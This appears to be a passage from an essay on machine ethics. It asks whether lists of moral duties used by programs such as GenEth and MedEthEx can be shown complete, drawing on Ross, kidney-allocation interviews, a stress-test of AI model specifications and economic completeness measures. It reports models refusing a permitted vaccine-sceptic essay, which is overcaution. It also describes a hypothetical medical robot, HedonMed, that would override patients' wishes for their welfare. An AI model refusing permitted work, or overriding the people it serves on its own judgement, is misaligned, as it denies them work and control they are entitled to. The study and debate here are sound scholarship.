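GenEth's list for the medication reminder grew from no duties to four over four cases. Ross also left his own list open to change. He offered his seven duties "without claiming completeness or finality", though he was much surer of the individual entries. He thought it as self-evident as anything could be that a promise gives the other person a moral claim, and he compared such principles to the axioms of geometry. The course notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* summarise his position as being that the list is accurate as far as it goes. A contradictory pair of cases can show that the list is incomplete, but it can't show that promises don't matter.

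Ross also argued that even a complete list would leave a gap, because almost any act will eventually do some good or harm to many people, and so will be right or wrong in respects that nobody knows about. The chance that the silent patient in case E has had a stroke is a gap of this sort, since the list already included harm.

### Lengthening and shortening Ross's list

Robert Audi, in *The Good in the Right* (2004), added two duties to Ross's: to preserve and enhance people's freedom, and to treat them respectfully. Freedom is close to autonomy, which GenEth's ethicist also had to add. Respectfulness is more unusual because it concerns how someone acts. Suppose a robot can tell a patient gently or curtly that a nurse is coming, and neither way does enough harm to affect the scores. The two actions then get the same scores on all four of GenEth's duties. If an ethicist prefers the gentle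 one, GenEth can't accept the case, because the preferred action must score better on at least one duty. A single case can therefore show that a duty is missing, without a contradictory pair.

A critic may call the list a mere heap if anyone can lengthen it. David McNaughton answers this charge in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) by reading Ross as looking for basic duties from which the others derive. The duty not to lie, for instance, derives from fidelity, because speakers implicitly promise to say what they think, and from non-maleficence, because lies usually hurt someone. Arguably, neither reason applies in a bluffing game such as Cheat.

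On this reading, the list is too long if one entry derives from others, and too short if some moral consideration derives from none of its entries. Ross later brought justice and self-improvement under beneficence, which left beneficence, non-maleficence, fidelity, gratitude and reparation. McNaughton compares the result to Euclid's geometry, which is a system even though it has five axioms rather than one.

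If the scores on the basic duties determine the score on a derived duty, two cases with the same profile must also get the same derived score, so adding a derived duty cannot resolve a contradictory pair. Cases B and E had the same scores for harm, benefit and autonomy but different scores for interaction. So either interaction is a basic duty, it derives from something not on the list, or one of the old scores was wrong. The last seems most likely if silence matters mainly as a sign of danger.

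A short list of basic duties makes a neater theory, but it can be harder to use. A scorer can usually tell whether a robot lied, but needs more judgement to decide whether the lie broke an implicit promise. However, a program that simply counts lies will classify bluffing in the card game Cheat as wrong, even though the rules allow it.

### Why consistent cases don't prove a list complete

One contradictory pair of cases can show that a list of duties is incomplete, once the ethicist has ruled out errors, coarse scales and conditions on existing duties. Consistent cases cannot show that the list is complete, however many there are, because the next case may need a new duty.

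Consistent cases are some evidence that the list of duties is complete if they are chosen at random. Suppose one case in a hundred needs a duty that is not on the list. The chance that 100 random cases include no such case is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. For 300 cases it is about 5 per cent. But a case that needs a missing duty causes a contradiction only if its verdict clashes with another case's. If an ethicist enters the case of the contagious patient who refuses an antibiotic but never the case of the noncontagious one, the program may learn to challenge every refusal with those scores, and no contradiction will expose the mistake.

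Completeness might instead follow from a deeper theory. McNaughton reports Audi's suggestion that Ross's duties could all have a common basis, such as Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. With such a theory, one could work out the full list of duties instead of waiting for counterexamples. McNaughton leaves open whether the duties would still be distinct from one another. The theory itself might also leave something out, and the obvious way to check is to try it on cases.

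Some missing duties would never cause a contradiction, however many cases the ethicist entered. Suppose that on one ward the distress of a patient's relatives always rises and falls with the harm to the patient. A duty to spare relatives distress would then get the same scores as the duty to minimise harm in every case, so adding it could neither remove a contradiction nor create one. Without it, the program would give the right verdicts for only part of the right reason, and its verdict might be wrong for a patient who had no relatives.

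A duty may also be missing because nothing in the program's work involves it. The medication cases involve no promises, so fidelity never comes up, and a reminder program can do without it. But if the manufacturer later lets the robot promise patients to keep secrets from their families, the old list will be incomplete for the new job.

The most serious omission is a duty that all the experts overlook. Doctors were once expected to decide on their patients' behalf. If doctors from that time had trained GenEth and judged every refusal of treatment by harm and benefit alone, their verdicts would have been consistent, and the program would never have prompted them to name autonomy as a duty. A single dissenter might not have helped, because the Andersons insisted on agreement among ethicists, which would have kept the dissenter's verdicts out of the training cases.

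### Asking people before showing them a list

Researchers can look for considerations that one panel has overlooked by asking a wider range of people. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. The interviewers asked which facts about a patient should and should not matter before going through a list. Participants then chose between patients described by six features: expected years of life gained, number of dependants, obesity level, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and any serious crimes.

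Almost everyone mentioned age without prompting, and three people brought up lifestyle, such as healthy habits. When the interviewer asked about smoking and drinking, others said they were relevant too. Some of them thought a patient's habits may show whether they will look after the new kidney. Others would give lower priority to people who had behaved irresponsibly.

The backward-looking view could easily produce a contradictory pair. Suppose two patients match on all six features, but one ignored a doctor's warnings about drinking. A participant might choose the careful patient over a third patient, but choose that third patient over the drinker. The six features would be the same in both comparisons, so no weighting of them could explain both choices.

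Even a listed feature can stand for several considerations. Some participants cared about time on the waiting list because it indicated urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because it was fair to put the longest-waiting patients first. If the reason is fairness, every extra year should count, but several participants concerned about dialysis gave the wait much weight only when it reached five to ten years, the average life expectancy they had been told to assume. A single column for waiting time would not show this difference.

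Other answers call for conditions instead of new duties. Two participants thought that dependants matter only if they, or the patient, are young. While discussing a feature, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether it was relevant. One had dismissed working hours, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

Interviews like these are a good source of candidate duties, but they don't establish which candidates belong on the list. Participants disagreed about whether past conduct should count at all, and some thought it unfair to favour people with dependants. Twenty interviews are also too few to tell how common each view is. And if a whole society overlooks something, its members won't mention it to an interviewer.

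### Disagreement between AI models

AI companies write much longer lists in their model specifications, which are documents that set out how they want their AI models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in these documents by finding requests that different models handled differently.

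The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a catalogue of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in ordinary use. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, such as a request for a confident paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will certainly halve its IT costs. Adding variants that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and a language model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers differed substantially.

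OpenAI's specification was the only detailed one publicly available at the time, so the researchers used it to check whether disagreement among models pointed to faults in the text. Three AI judges assessed the answers of five OpenAI models. A majority of the judges found all five answers non-compliant or doubtful in 1.1 per cent of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the five models strongly disagreed. The rate rose with disagreement, from 0.7 per cent at low levels to 9.7 per cent at high ones.

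If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In one scenario, helping with a risky request broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to assume that users mean well. Both duties were already listed and no principle settled the conflict between them, so this case doesn't call for a new duty. A request for help with building self-defence tools comes closer to showing a gap in the list. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer, although the researchers thought some were clearly better. Like two GenEth cases with the same duty profile, the answers differed in a way that the specification did not capture.

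Disagreement between models is weaker evidence than one ethicist's opposite verdicts, because the models may have been trained differently. The judges were also unreliable, with any two agreeing only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Because the researchers built the scenarios to force hard choices, the figures don't show how often the same problems arise in ordinary use.

Agreement between models can also hide a fault. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that, under the specification, models should be willing to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Whether the refusals or the rule should change, a search for disagreement would have missed the problem. GenEth has the same weakness when all the ethicists overlook the same thing.

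### The chance that the next case needs a new duty

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. For duties, the estimated chance that the next case will involve a new duty is the share of cases so far that involve a duty found in no other case.

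If a case involves a duty that no other case in the set involves, it would have needed a new duty had it come last. When cases arrive at random, any of them could have come last, so the share of cases with a duty of their own estimates the chance that a new case will need a new duty.

Of GenEth's four reminder cases, only case A involves harm and only case E involves interaction, which gives an estimate of 2 in 4. But interaction is on the list only because the ethicist chose to resolve the contradiction between cases B and E by adding it. The other two ways of resolving the contradiction give different estimates.

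| Repair of case E | Duties found in only one case | Estimated chance of a new duty |
|---|---|---|
| Add a duty to maximise interaction | Harm, interaction | 2 in 4 |
| Silence is not a refusal | Harm | 1 in 4 |
| Silence may signal danger | None | 0 in 4 |

Four cases are too few for a useful estimate, and these four are not a random sample. GenEth searches for clashes, so new duties come up more often than they would in a robot's ordinary work. The ethicist also has little reason to enter another case about harm once the principle handles it correctly, so harm remains a duty found in only one case, even if half the medicines on a real ward prevent serious harm.

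Hand-picking can also make the estimate too low. Autonomy and beneficence appear in all four of MedEthEx's training cases, and nonmaleficence appears in two. No duty appears only once, so the estimate is zero, yet the program cannot represent the risk of infecting other patients. To get a meaningful figure, the researchers would have to draw cases at random from a hospital's records and have ethicists judge each one. Even then, the figure would cover only the duties the ethicists noticed.

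### Good principles for incomplete lists

A measure of "completeness" from economics sounds as if it might answer the question directly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define it as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) ÷ (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error)

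The lowest possible error is that of the best rule that uses only the recorded features. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, estimated it with a lookup table, which groups observations with the same features and finds the best prediction for each group.

One of their examples used nearly 22,000 strings of eight coin flips that people had made up while trying to seem random. The task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50 per cent chance had an error of 0.25, the best existing model had 0.2492, and the lookup table had 0.2441. The model's completeness was therefore 0.0008 ÷ 0.0059, or about 14 per cent, so a better theory could achieve much more of the possible improvement using the same seven flips. A leading theory of how people value gambles still made large errors but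 was 95 per cent complete, so improving on it much would require new features.

A principle can be 100 per cent complete and still get a case wrong, as cases A, B and C show with the ethicist's first scores. Suppose these are the only cases and the naive rule is a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. B and C have the same profile and opposite verdicts, so every rule based on profiles gets at least one of the three cases wrong. A principle that gets A and B right has an error of 1/3, the lowest possible, so it is 100 per cent complete. When the ethicist widens the scale for benefit, the lowest possible error drops to zero. The same principle, with the same verdicts, is then (1/2 − 1/3) ÷ (1/2 − 0), or 33 per cent, complete.

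A score of 100 per cent thus means that a principle makes the best possible use of its list, however bad the list is. Fudenberg and colleagues state that their measure depends on the recorded features and the choice of data. They also use lookup tables to compare sets of features. For example, knowing only how many of the seven flips were heads gave 59 per cent of the improvement that came from knowing the whole sequence.

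The same comparison could measure how much duty profiles omit. Suppose an ethicist who rereads full descriptions on different days gives the usual verdict 95 per cent of the time, but the best rule based on profiles predicts only 80 per cent of the verdicts. The difference of 15 percentage points would come from details that are in the descriptions but not in the profiles. The comparison would not show which details those are, or detect anything missing from the descriptions themselves.

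A very flexible theory can be highly complete just because it can fit anything, and two later works address this separate weakness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with "restrictiveness", a measure of how poorly a model can fit invented data. A program that added one duty for every contradiction would score well on completeness and badly on restrictiveness. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the 2022 measure considers only the best-fitting version of a theory, and proposes one that also accounts for the theory's other possible predictions. Both still treat the best rule for the recorded features as perfect, so neither can detect a missing duty.

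### A finite list, a single duty or no complete list

In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson said that the set of ethically relevant features is probably not infinite. Susan Leigh Anderson added that, for the foreseeable future, machines are likely to work in particular domains where only a limited number of features arise. This is plausible, and a good reason to build a list for medication reminders before attempting one for all of ethics.

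Even a finite list of duties can take a very long time to complete. Suppose a domain has 100 rare considerations, each arising in one case in a thousand. After 500 random cases, about 61 of the considerations will not have come up, and about 6 per cent of new cases will involve at least one of those. The boundaries of a domain are not fixed either. The contagious patient's refusal, for example, falls within MedEthEx's domain but outside its list of duties.

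At the other extreme, the list might have only one entry. Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that people have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, even if it isn't the best, and by welfare they mean happiness. Their imagined medical robot, HedonMed, respects a patient's autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. On rare occasions, it would override a patient's wishes for the sake of welfare.

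HedonMed would start with much the same expert judgements as the Andersons' eldercare robot, and would fall back on familiar moral rules when it lacked time or information. Its decisions could depart from those rules as it learned more. Lucas and Comstock would therefore respond to a contradictory pair by recalculating the happiness at stake or rejecting one of the verdicts, rather than by adding a duty.

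No contradictory pair could refute the view that happiness is all that matters, because a scorer can always give the preferred action a higher total for happiness. In case B, the scorer can count the patient's sense of control as adding more happiness than a little extra comfort. For the contagious patient, the scorer can include the happiness of everyone else on the ward. But if the scorer can adjust the totals to fit any verdict, a good fit is no evidence for the view. The view becomes testable only if someone can measure happiness without looking at the verdicts. Ross's choice between keeping a promise and doing equal good for a stranger would then be a fair test.

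The kidney interviews give the single-duty view mixed support. Keswani and colleagues found six broad priorities, and four of them, such as favouring the patients who would gain most, fit easily into a calculation of expected good. The other two, giving lower priority to patients who had been irresponsible and treating patients fairly, are harder to fit. Lucas and Comstock could reply that the participants who held those views were mistaken. Michael Anderson allows that net good might be the only relevant feature, but argues that a longer list may still be needed to explain the reasoning behind a decision. A nurse learns more from "this would prevent harm but go against her wishes" than from a single total of net good.

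Particularists expect every list of duties to fail eventually, because they accept holism about reasons. They would predict a long series of revisions, but a finite list with many rare entries would also need one. The kind of revision is therefore better evidence than the number. Adding the risk of infection leaves harm, benefit and autonomy unchanged. Redefining fidelity to exclude coerced promises, then promises obtained by deception, then promises that nobody had the right to make, changes an existing duty. If ethicists working through random cases from one domain gradually stopped finding new duties but kept having to redefine the old ones, that would favour the particularists, whereas if both kinds of revision became rare, that would favour the Andersons. GenEth's two main published examples use four reminder cases and six driving cases, far too few to show either trend.
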